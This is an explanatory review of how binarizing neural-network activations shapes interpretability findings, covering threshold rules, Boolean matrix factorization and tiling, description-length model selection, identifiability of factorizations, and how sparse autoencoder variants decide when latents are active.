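# How discretizing activations shapes what interpretability methods find

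## What is being discretized, and at which steps?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and outputs one number, which is its activation on the given input. The weights are set by training rather than by hand, so a developer can have every number in a network and still not know how the network reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the field's work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

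Activations are real numbers, but the explanations that interpretability researchers propose are mostly yes-or-no statements, such as that a neuron detects dogs, a feature was on, or certain connections carry a behaviour. At some step between the two, a researcher discretizes the numbers, and the choice of step and rule affects what the researcher finds.

### The activation table

*Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022) defines a table of activations in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the activation of neuron *j* on input *i*. Each row shows how a layer represents one input, and each column shows how one neuron responds across the whole dataset.

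An "input" can be a whole photograph or document, a single token (a word or piece of a word) or a single pixel. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 earlier evaluation methods into one notation, and they include methods that use each of these kinds of input as rows. A column can hold any number that depends on the input, such as the activation of a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active latents chosen out of many.

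### Features, neurons and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents internally, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Interpretation would be simpler if every neuron were monosemantic, with one neuron per feature. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are often polysemantic too, so the usual building blocks of a network are poor units of explanation.

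The leading account of why is superposition. On this account a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction, meaning a particular mix of neurons, and the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues worked the idea out in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks and were much less sure about the geometry they had seen. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the layer's activations as a sum,

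h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where fᵢ is the value of feature *i*, wᵢ is its direction, and the number of features *d* exceeds the number of neurons.

The smallest example uses a single neuron. Two features, each 0 or 1, point in opposite directions, so the neuron outputs h = f₁ − f₂. An output of 1 means only feature 1 is active, −1 means only feature 2 is, and 0 means neither or both are. If each feature is active independently with probability *p*, both are active with probability p². A decoder that reads positive outputs as feature 1 and negative outputs as feature 2 explains a share 1 − p/(1−p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rare. The best linear decoder explains at most half. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are sparse, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for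 it, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

Binarizing that neuron at zero assigns 1 only to inputs with feature 1 alone. Inputs with feature 2 alone, both features, or neither all get 0, so feature 2 disappears from the table even though the neuron represented it well.

Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. In a layer of two neurons, two features can have directions at right angles to each other and still each affect both neurons, if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. One neuron then outputs (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the other (f₁ + f₂)/√2. These two real numbers identify all four combinations of features. But if each output is recorded as 1 when it is above zero and 0 otherwise, feature 2 alone and both features together produce the same row, 0 1. No choice of one threshold per neuron keeps all four combinations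 distinct.

Features alone do not explain behaviour, so researchers also look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections that they say carry out a particular behaviour. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the goal of circuit analysis is to find the smallest such subset. Researchers must therefore decide whether to keep or remove each candidate connection.

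### Rules for binarizing

Binarization replaces each activation with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and with 0 otherwise. The usual rules differ in how they set the threshold.

- Above zero. Many networks pass each neuron's sum through a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Zero is then an obvious border between silent and firing, and Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What’s in the Box?*, cut there.
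- Above a fixed number. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, mention a text-classification method by Gallifant and colleagues that adds up SAE activations over a text's tokens and cuts each total at 1.
- Above the unit's own mean or median. This allows for neurons that run high or low in general. Hirth and Hanika tried mean and median cuts, including a separate median for each neuron, though zero served them better.
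- Above a percentile. Network Dissection, a method from 2017 for labelling units in image networks, keeps the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, as *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) recounts. Every unit is then on equally often, whether or not it has anything to detect.
- Among the *k* largest on an input. Here the units compete within a row. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, call this relative activation: a latent with a positive score can still go off because others scored higher. With a plain cut at zero a latent's state depends on its own score only.

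The following table shows one version of each rule applied to the same twelve invented activations, from three neurons (A, B and C) on four photographs.

| Photograph | Activations (A, B, C) | Above 0 | Above 1 | Above unit's mean | Top quarter of unit | Largest on input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2, 3.4, 0.0 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Cat | 0.4, 1.5, 0.0 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
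| Car | 0.0, 2.5, 5.0 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| Flower | 3.4, 0.6, 0.2 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |

The number of ones falls from nine to three across the rules. The dog and the cat get identical rows under "above 0", "above 1" and "largest on input", so a search for inputs that share a firing pattern would group them under those three rules but not under the other two. Rules that keep the same number of ones can also place them differently. The mean rule and the largest-on-input rule both keep four, but the mean rule has neuron B on for the car, while the largest-on-input rule has it on for the cat.

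### Before, inside or after the decomposition

Some methods discretize activations before searching for structure, so no later step can recover the information this removes. For each sample, Fischer and colleagues threshold a network's activations at zero and record the neurons of two layers in a single binary row. They then search these rows for rules of the form "when these neurons in one layer are active, those in the other usually are too". Boolean factorization also starts from a binary table, which it approximates by an OR of a few all-ones blocks.

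Discretization can also be part of the decomposition itself. An ordinary SAE rebuilds a layer's activations by adding up the directions of its active latents, each scaled by how strongly the latent fires. Quirke and colleagues keep the *k* strongest latents on each token and set every positive one to exactly 1, so each latent contributes either a fixed direction or nothing. The common TopK design is milder because it sets the weaker latents to zero but keeps the magnitudes of the rest. Both methods discretize during training, so the latents can adapt to it, unlike the neurons of a network that has already been trained.

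After the decomposition, the labelling and scoring steps introduce cutoffs. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) studies labels that are logical formulas, such as (Cat OR Car) AND White. The method marks the image locations where a neuron's activation falls in a chosen range, commonly the top 0.5%, and searches for the formula whose matching locations overlap most with the marked ones. It measures overlap by intersection over union, which is the number of locations in both sets divided by the number in either. Network Dissection adds a second cutoff by counting a unit as a detector for a concept only if this ratio exceeds 0.04.

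Label scores use the same binary column. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a "pets" neuron that fires on three of six pictures (two dogs and a cat). If the score is the share of firing pictures that the label covers, "animal" does as well as "pet". If it is the share of labelled pictures on which the neuron fires, "dog" and "cat" do as well as "pet". Intersection over union scores "pet" above all three. But all of these scores ignore activation strength, so they would be the same for a neuron that also activated weakly, just under the threshold, on the bear in one of the other pictures. In circuit analysis, researchers discretize again at a late step, when they drop connections whose measured effect is too small to draw.

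Methods that keep magnitudes therefore only postpone discretization. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic recipe for naming an SAE latent, which is to show a language model some texts on which the latent's value is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the high ones share. Someone has to decide which texts count as high. Their definition of an interpretable feature also includes a yes-or-no distinction, since the feature's values must correspond to the "presence or absence of a single concept".

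### Why researchers cut, and what they may lose

The main appeal of reducing activations to zeros and ones is that the results are easier to read. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fit a threshold to each important neuron and combine statements about which neurons exceed their thresholds into logical rules. For the image classifier ResNet, they report a rule that labels a picture a dog when it shows a nose, legs and ears. Binary activations also allow set logic. Zhang and colleagues treat both a human concept and a latent as sets of inputs, so they can judge whether a latent stands for "tiger" by how closely the two sets match, and can express the requirement that several latents fire together as an intersection of sets.

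Binary information is also easy to count. A row of 16 zeros and ones has 65,536 possible forms and holds at most 16 bits, whereas a real number has no such limit unless its precision is fixed. Quirke and colleagues give this limit as a motive for using binary latents, because an SAE might encode uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each latent, which it can't do if latents are only on or off.

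Discretizing speeds up each comparison in a search, because two binary columns can be compared by counting matches, but the number of combinations to compare remains enormous. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that an exhaustive search for logical labels would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in one standard setting. Miettinen and Neumann (2020), in *Recent Developments in Boolean Matrix Factorization*, note that finding the best Boolean factorization is computationally hard.

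*A Bayesian Boolean Matrix Factorization with Application to Copy Number Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work on gene-expression data to argue that discretizing first need not lose information and can make the result more robust to noise. That is plausible where a quantity has two states and the remaining variation is measurement error. It is less clearly right for activations, because researchers can read them exactly and later layers receive the undiscretized values. Fischer and colleagues concede that their cut may discard activation strengths that later layers use.

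Hirth and Hanika compared results before and after binarization. They matched each input's row of activations to the nearest class, represented by its row of output weights, and counted how often this reproduced the network's own answer. For DenseNet201, an image classifier with ReLU units, agreement was 97.2% with real numbers and 0.0% after binarizing both activations and weights. For EfficientNet-B7, whose units can output negative numbers, it only fell from 98.5% to 95.7%. They attribute the difference to ReLU, which produces no negative values for "off" to represent. Yet binarizing helped a decision tree reproduce the answers of a VGG16 network on fruit photographs, where the network's added layers had both positive and negative outputs. The tree matched the network on 1.8% of images using the real-valued table and 97.7% using the binary one. Nearest-neighbour matching on the same real-valued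 table reached 99.8%, so the table already contained the information, and binarizing made it usable for a tree.

They also call the choice of threshold a difficult problem that depends on the task. Changing the threshold can change a neuron's labels even when the network stays the same. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), lowering the threshold gave neurons more colour labels and fewer object labels. The paper favours the interpretation that neurons recognize different concepts at different activation levels, in which case both sets of labels describe the network. Alternatively, some of the labels may be artifacts of the threshold. The same ambiguity applies to any discretized result. The obvious test is to change the discretization rule and see whether the finding remains, but a finding that disappears isn't necessarily false,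 since it may hold only at high activations.

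## How do Boolean factorization and tiling find patterns in zeros and ones?

After binarization, each cell of an activation table records only whether a neuron fired on an input. Boolean factorization and tiling search this table for groups of neurons that fire on the same inputs, and try to account for the table's 1s with as few groups as possible. Both methods come from data mining, where the tables often recorded which products shoppers bought or which words documents contained. The mathematics doesn't depend on what the rows and columns represent.

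### The Boolean product

Suppose three neurons have these binary activations on three photographs (the example is invented).

| Photograph | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons A and B both fire on the two photographs with a dog, and B and C both fire on the two with a car. Each of these blocks is a tile, a set of rows and a set of columns that intersect in cells that are all or nearly all ones. Together, the dog tile and the car tile cover all seven ones and neither of the zeros. They overlap in one cell, neuron B on the photograph that shows both a dog and a car. On this reading, B is polysemantic because it belongs to both tiles.

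A Boolean factorization stores the two tiles as two smaller tables. The usage table U has a row for each photograph and lists the tiles it uses: (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1). The pattern table V has a row for each tile and lists the neurons in it: (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). The Boolean product of U and V gives back the original table X:

X_ij = (U_i1 AND V_1j) OR (U_i2 AND V_2j) OR … OR (U_ik AND V_kj),

where *k* is the number of tiles. This is matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition. In the shared cell it gives (1 AND 1) OR (1 AND 1), which is 1, while ordinary addition would give 2. Under OR a cell needs at least one tile to cover it, and further tiles make no difference.

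The Boolean rank of a table is the smallest *k* for which an exact Boolean factorization exists. For this table, it is 2. One tile isn't enough, because a tile containing both "A on the dog" and "C on the car" would also have to contain "A on the car", which is a zero. Ordinary rank is the smallest *k* for an exact factorization when the factors may hold any real numbers and combine by ordinary arithmetic. The determinant of this table is −1, which isn't zero, so its ordinary rank is 3.

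So OR needs one fewer factor here, but for other tables it can need one more. *Factorization of Binary Matrices* (DeSantis, Skau and colleagues, 2020) gives a table with rows (1,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0), (0,1,0,1) and (0,0,1,1). Its ordinary rank is 3, because the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first. Its Boolean rank is 4, because OR has no subtraction.

They also prove that if a factorization into nonnegative real numbers reproduces a binary table exactly, replacing every positive number in the factors with 1 gives an exact Boolean factorization. This works because a sum of nonnegative products is positive exactly when at least one of the products is. A researcher can therefore factorize first and discretize afterwards, but may end up with more tiles than necessary. For example, the dog-and-car table needs three nonnegative factors but only two tiles.

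*The PRIMPing Routine* (Hess, Morik and Piatkowski, 2017) shows how overlapping patterns affect approximate factorizations. The paper uses two nonnegative factors to approximate a table with rows (1,1,1,0), (1,1,1,1) and (0,1,1,1). The middle row belongs to both patterns and gets a weight of about 0.6 on each, which makes its overlapping cells slightly too large and its other cells about 0.7 instead of 1. Rounding all the factor values at 0.5 and multiplying in the ordinary way then puts 2s in the overlapping cells. The Boolean product of the same rounded factors matches the table exactly.

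### Tiles, bases and concepts

*Tiling Databases* (Geerts, Goethals and Mielikäinen, 2004) introduced tiles to summarize large binary databases. Data miners had usually ranked sets of columns by the number of rows that contain all the columns in the set, a count that cannot rise as the set grows. The paper instead ranked tiles by area, the number of rows times the number of columns. For a collection of tiles, it counted each covered cell once, even where tiles overlap.

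They justified using area on the grounds that it measures how much a tiling reveals about the table. There are 512 possible 3×3 binary tables. Knowing that the dog and car tiles are present fixes seven of the nine cells, which leaves only four possible tables. In general, tiles with a total area of *a* in an *n*×*m* table leave 2^(nm−a) possibilities.

Their tiles allow no exceptions, so one missing 1 in the middle of a large block breaks it up. *The Discrete Basis Problem* (Miettinen, Mielikäinen and colleagues, 2008) allows exceptions. Given a binary table and a number *k*, the task is to find binary matrices U and V whose Boolean product differs from the table in as few cells as possible. They wanted binary factors because real-valued factors of binary data are hard to interpret. Karaev, Miettinen and Vreeken write in *Getting to Know the Unknown Unknowns* that tiling can model only false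 1s, while Boolean factorization assumes about as many false 0s as false 1s.

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille founded in the early 1980s, finds the same blocks by a different method. It starts with any set of columns, finds all the rows that have a 1 in every one of them, and then finds all the columns those rows share. The result is a formal concept, a tile that contains only 1s and can't be enlarged by another row or column without including a 0. The dog-and-car table has four: the dog tile, the car tile, neuron B with all three photographs, and the middle photograph with all three neurons.

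Radim Belohlavek and Vilem Vychodil proved that some exact factorization with the fewest tiles uses only formal concepts. Each tile in an exact factorization can be enlarged until it is a formal concept. The enlarged tiles still contain only ones and cover everything the old ones covered, so the factorization stays exact without needing more tiles. An algorithm looking for the smallest exact factorization can therefore ignore every tile that isn't a formal concept. The argument fails if tiles may contain zeros, so it doesn't show which tiles to consider for the best approximate factorization.

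### Why the search is hard

A table with 300 columns has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets of columns, and each could define a tile. Geerts and colleagues proved that even finding the largest tile is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. This is because the table can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each row and each column and a line joining a row to a column wherever the table has a 1. A tile is then a group of row points and column points in which every row point is joined to every column point, and finding the largest such group was already known to be NP-hard.

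Finding a nearly optimal factorization is also hard. According to Hess and colleagues, Miettinen and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any fixed factor of the smallest possible one, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. If a perfect factorization exists, the smallest error is zero. Any multiple of zero is also zero, so an algorithm with this guarantee would have to find a perfect factorization.

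Geerts and colleagues choose tiles greedily, so they don't have to compare whole combinations of tiles. At each step they add the tile that covers the most ones not yet covered. If they find the best such tile at every step, *k* greedily chosen tiles cover at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many ones as the best *k* tiles.

Finding the best tile at each step is still NP-hard, so the algorithm searches through sets of columns and prunes branches of the search. Area can go up or down as a set grows: in the example, neuron A alone gives a tile of area 2, A and B give 4, and all three neurons give 3. Because a small tile can lead to a larger one, the algorithm computes an upper limit on the area of any tile further along a branch, and abandons the branch only if that limit is too low.

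Asso, the method that Miettinen and colleagues proposed for the discrete basis problem, also adds one tile at a time. It chooses the columns first, then the rows that should use them. Neither algorithm revises an early tile that later turns out to be a poor choice.

### Choosing the number of tiles

More tiles can always reduce the error. With a tile for each distinct row, the fit is perfect and the factorization explains nothing. The usual way to choose *k* is minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Imagine sending the table to someone as a message in two parts, first the tiles and then whatever the receiver needs to rebuild the table from them. The best model M for the data D gives the shortest total:

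L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D | M).

An extra tile lengthens the first part, so it is worth adding only if it shortens the second part by more. The lengths depend on the code, and researchers have proposed several. The simplest that Hess and colleagues review comes from an algorithm called Panda. Under this code, the total length is the number of ones in U and V plus the number of cells where the Boolean product is wrong.

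Hess and colleagues also use a code table, in which every tile and every single column has its own codeword, with shorter codewords for the ones used more often. Let u_s be the number of rows that use tile *s*, e_j the number of wrong cells in column *j*, and T the sum of all the u's and e's. The codeword for tile *s* then takes −log₂(u_s/T) bits, and the one for column *j* takes −log₂(e_j/T). The second part of the message lists, for each row, the tiles it uses and the columns to correct:

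L(D | M) = −Σ_s u_s log₂(u_s/T) − Σ_j e_j log₂(e_j/T).

The first part describes the code table itself:

L(M) = Σ_s [Σ_(j in s) c_j − log₂(u_s/T)] + Σ_j [c_j − log₂(e_j/T)].

Here c_j is the number of bits used to name column *j*, equal to −log₂ of that column's share of all the ones in the table. The first sum includes only tiles that at least one row uses, and the last sum includes only columns with errors.

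We can compare the two codes on ten photographs of each kind from the example, which give 30 rows and 70 ones. One exact description uses the overlapping dog and car tiles, and another uses three separate tiles, one for each kind of photograph.

| Description | Ones in U | Ones in V | Wrong cells | Panda's cost | Code-table cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiles | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 119 |
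| Dog and car tiles | 40 | 4 | 0 | 44 | 48 |
| One tile per kind | 30 | 7 | 0 | 37 | 63 |

Panda's cost function favours three tiles, with "dog and car" as the third, because each photograph then uses only one. The code table favours the two overlapping tiles because, with only two codewords in use, each takes 1 bit, whereas three equally common codewords take about 1.6 bits each. Adding photographs wouldn't make the two agree, since the gap grows with the number of rows. *Hybrid restricted master problem for Boolean matrix factorisation* (Visscher, Forbes and Yau, 2025) reports more generally that commonly used complexity costs can favour sparser factorizations with more tiles.

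The bias can also go the other way. Hess and colleagues ran both codes through the same optimizer on synthetic tables with 25 planted tiles. The version with Panda's cost usually found too few. The code-table version found close to 25 on sparse tables but considerably more when the planted tiles were denser and overlapped more. On those denser tables, the Panda version recovered the planted tiles more accurately, despite missing about five of them. A count of the patterns in a network's activations depends partly on the code, so it needs to be checked with a different one.

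### Relaxing the problem and rounding back

The optimizer in that comparison, PAL-Tiling, avoids greedy choices by letting the cells of U and V take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. All the tiles can then change together in small steps. Hess and colleagues call its code-table version PRIMP.

1. Fill U and V with random values between 0 and 1, with room for a set number of tiles (ten in most of the experiments).
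2. Hold U fixed and move V a small step in the direction that most reduces a smooth cost, then hold V fixed and move U. The smooth cost combines the squared error of the ordinary product with a smooth approximation of the code-table length.
3. As part of each such step, push every value towards 0 or 1. A value *x* of at most 0.5 becomes *x* − 2α, but no less than 0, and a larger value becomes *x* + 2α, but no more than 1, where α is the step size. With α = 0.05, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.2 and 0.7 becomes 0.8.
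4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3 (50,000 in the experiments), round U and V to zeros and ones. PRIMP tries 21 thresholds for each, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and keeps the pair with the shortest exact description under the Boolean product.
5. Count the tiles that still have more than one row and more than one column. If some of the available places are unused, stop. Otherwise add room for more tiles and return to step 2.

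The push in step 3 comes from a penalty of 1 − |1 − 2x| on each value x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at ½. The push is a proximal step, which means it moves each value to the point that best balances a lower penalty against staying close to the current value.

Step 2 uses ordinary addition, so PRIMP penalizes overlapping tiles throughout the search and applies OR only when it rounds. Rounding can still recover an overlap, as the earlier table with weights of 0.6 shows, but this is not guaranteed. The theory behind the optimizer guarantees only that the search settles at a point where small changes no longer improve the smooth objective. A much better factorization may exist elsewhere.

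Dalleiger and Vreeken (2022), in *Efficiently Factorizing Boolean Matrices using Proximal Gradient Descent*, object that searching over pairs of rounding thresholds is expensive and happens only after the fact. Their algorithm, Elbmf, also alternates between U and V, but it increases the pressure towards 0 and 1 as it runs. It penalizes each value by its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, using a mixture of the plain distance (with weight κ) and the squared distance (with weight λ). Leaving out κ, the push after each gradient step is

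x → x/(1 + λ) if x ≤ ½, and x → (x + λ)/(1 + λ) otherwise.

When λ is 1, a value of 0.7 moves to 0.85 and a value of 0.3 moves to 0.15. When λ is 9, the same values move to 0.97 and 0.03. λ starts small and grows because a large λ at the start would fix the cells before the algorithm had found any structure.

In a test on 400×300 tables with five planted tiles and 10% noise, Dalleiger and Vreeken increased λ by 5% per iteration. The factors were almost binary after about 250 iterations, and rounding them hardly changed the error. With a constant λ, the factors stayed far from binary for all 1,000 iterations. Elbmf still has a threshold, since it pushes each value toward zero or one depending on which side of ½ the value lies. But it does this gradually, so the other values can adjust along the way, which they can't do when rounding comes at the end.

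### When several factorizations fit equally well

Even a perfect search may find several equally good answers. With two tiles, the dog-and-car table has only one. One tile must lie within the dog block to cover "A on the dog", and the other must lie within the car block to cover "C on the car". Each tile must then fill its whole block to cover the remaining 1s.

DeSantis and colleagues show that a table of Boolean rank *k* has a unique factorization, apart from the order of the tiles, if it contains *k* rows and *k* columns whose crossing cells have exactly one 1 in each row and each column. For activations, this means that every tile has at least one input and at least one neuron that belong to no other tile. In the example, these are the dog-only and car-only photographs and neurons A and C.

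The table with rows (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) has Boolean rank 3, and exactly two sets of three tiles cover it. One set has a tile for each row, and the other has a tile for each column. All six tiles are formal concepts, so restricting the search to formal concepts rules out neither set.

The same ambiguity can remain no matter how much data is collected. Suppose that on each of thousands of inputs, either two of three neurons fire, all three fire, or none do. One explanation is that there are three features, each driving a different pair of neurons, so every neuron is polysemantic. Another is that each neuron is monosemantic, with its own feature, but no feature ever occurs alone. Both explanations can produce the same firing patterns with the same frequencies. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models*, use this arrangement of links as an example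 of one that data cannot identify. An input on which exactly one neuron fired would rule out the polysemantic explanation, but if that explanation is true, no such input will appear.

They also prove that the links can be identified if and only if no other set of links, with the same number of features, could produce all the same firing patterns. The proof assumes that the data include every combination of features that the neurons can tell apart. Earlier results had required each feature to have a neuron that responds to it alone. Lin and Xu show that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if six neurons each respond to a different pair of four features, the links are identifiable even though none of the neurons is monosemantic.

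A standard solver can check a given set of links once the question of whether a rival exists is written as a logical formula. In a simulation with 1,000 random sets of links between 50 observed variables and 10 features, all the sets were identifiable, although 62.3% of them had no variable that responded to only one feature.

That result is encouraging, but it probably doesn't carry over directly to neurons. The simulation had five observed variables per feature, while superposition means having more features than neurons. The assumption about combinations is also hard to meet, because ten features have up to 1,024 combinations, and if features are rare, most of them will hardly ever occur.

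Changing a single entry can also make a unique factorization non-unique. DeSantis and colleagues start from a table with rows (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), which has a unique factorization into three tiles. Changing the last 0 in the third row to a 1 leaves the Boolean rank at 3 but allows several factorizations. One tile can cover both ones in the third row, or the new 1 can share a tile with the 1 below it. Requiring every tile to be a formal concept would select a single factorization here, in which two tiles overlap, but that requirement is only a convention.

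In a binarized activation table, a single activation slightly above the threshold instead of slightly below it can overturn an exact factorization. For noisy data, DeSantis and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the number of tiles that gives a stable approximate factorization rather than an exact one.

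## How do sparse autoencoders and other continuous methods find features?

Continuous methods factorize the activations themselves, so they treat a value just above zero and a value just below it as nearly the same. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder, in which each latent is still either on or off, but those that are on keep their strength.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE's encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list f of latent values, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of x. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

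f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each row of W_enc holds the weights used to compute one latent's score. The bias b_enc shifts each score, and ReLU then sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. The other bias, b_dec, is a fixed vector that the encoder subtracts from its input and the decoder adds back.

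Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which amounts to an assumption about noise. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ for each unit of latent activity. Researchers want few active latents, or a low L0, but L0 changes in jumps as latents turn on and off, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They use L1 as a substitute because it does. The L1 penalty also requires every decoder direction to have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all the latent values and doubling the lengths of all the directions.

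Replacing the L0 penalty with an L1 penalty makes every feature's strength come out too low, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength *a* and a single latent already has the right direction. The latent's best value *f* minimizes (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the latent outputs ½. The L1 penalty also removes any feature weaker than λ/2. An L0 penalty would instead add a fixed λ to the loss whenever the latent is on. Leaving the feature out adds a², so the latent should turn on when *a* exceeds √λ, and then at full strength. Under both penalties, λ determines how strong a feature must be for the latent to turn on.

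### Where each variant makes its cut

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why zero is a poor activation threshold. A latent's score is usually high when its feature is present, but it isn't always negative when the feature is absent. For example, the score might be 2.0 with the feature and 0.3 without it. ReLU keeps both scores, so the latent activates even when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.5 fixes this but also reduces the correct activation from 2.0 to 1.5. Setting scores below 0.5 to zero and leaving higher scores unchanged gives the correct values of 2.0 and 0.

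The newer variants all separate the question of whether a latent is on from the question of how strongly.

- Gated SAEs use one calculation for each question. The latent is on if W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate is above zero, and its strength is then ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag). The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. In practice the two calculations share their weights up to a scale factor, which makes the encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU.
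- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold θ. A score *z* stays as it is if it exceeds θ and becomes 0 otherwise. Training charges λ per active latent and learns θ along with the weights.
- TopK SAEs keep the *k* highest scores on each input, which fixes the number of active latents in advance. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) therefore trains them on reconstruction error alone.
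- BatchTopK SAEs process *n* inputs at once and keep the *n* × *k* highest scores in the whole batch, so some inputs get more latents than others.

The gradient for a JumpReLU threshold θ has to be estimated, because a tiny change in θ almost never changes the loss on any single input. The average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, since raising θ turns the latent off on a few of them. Training estimates that change from the inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around θ. If turning the latent on for those inputs reduces the error by less than the sparsity penalty λ, the threshold goes up.

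ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU latents turn on or off according to their own scores, whereas TopK latents compete for *k* places on each token. Suppose *k* is 2 and three latents score 4.0, 0.8 and 0.3 on one token and 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 on another. TopK keeps the 0.8 on the first token and drops the 2.0 on the second. BatchTopK instead keeps the four highest scores across both tokens, which leaves one latent on for the first token and three for the second. Whether a latent is on then depends on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this after training, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) switches to one fixed threshold for all latents, found by taking the smallest score kept in each of several batches and averaging them. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same, so in both papers the latents compete during training but not when researchers interpret them.

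Newer SAE designs do better on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for similar reconstruction, in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs matched or beat both Gated and TopK SAEs on reconstruction at every sparsity level (L0) tested.

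Good reconstruction doesn't establish that an SAE's latents correspond to the network's features. Testing that requires data with known features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy network that squeezes 32 features into 8 neurons and represents 22 of them well. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction nearly matched its own. With about four latents active, a TopK SAE recovered all 22 in each of three runs, while an L1-trained SAE recovered 77% on average. With a weaker penalty and about 15 active latents, the L1 SAE recovered only 15%.

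*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) got much worse results on a harder problem, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a variant called Matryoshka explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. The harder problem has 32 features per dimension rather than four, which may account for much of the difference. Nobody knows which problem is closer to a real language model.

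### Each encoder assumes a shape for concepts

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, offer a geometric reason why SAEs with different cuts find different features. They describe the encoder's last step as a projection. Given a list of scores *v*, it outputs the nearest list in some permitted set S:

g(v) = the π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖².

For ReLU, S contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the list must also have at most *k* nonzero entries. ReLU turns the scores (2, −1, 0.5) into (2, 0, 0.5), and TopK with *k* = 1 turns them into (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU equals ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ), where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A JumpReLU encoder therefore includes a binarization, because applying H is the same as adding ½ to each of its inputs and projecting the result onto lists of zeros and ones.

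The permitted set determines which inputs can turn a latent on. A ReLU or JumpReLU score is a weighted sum of activations, so the border between on and off is flat (a straight line with two neurons). Such a latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat border separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent is on in a region made of pyramids that share a tip, which suits concepts that differ in direction. But because TopK uses *k* latents on every input, it assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

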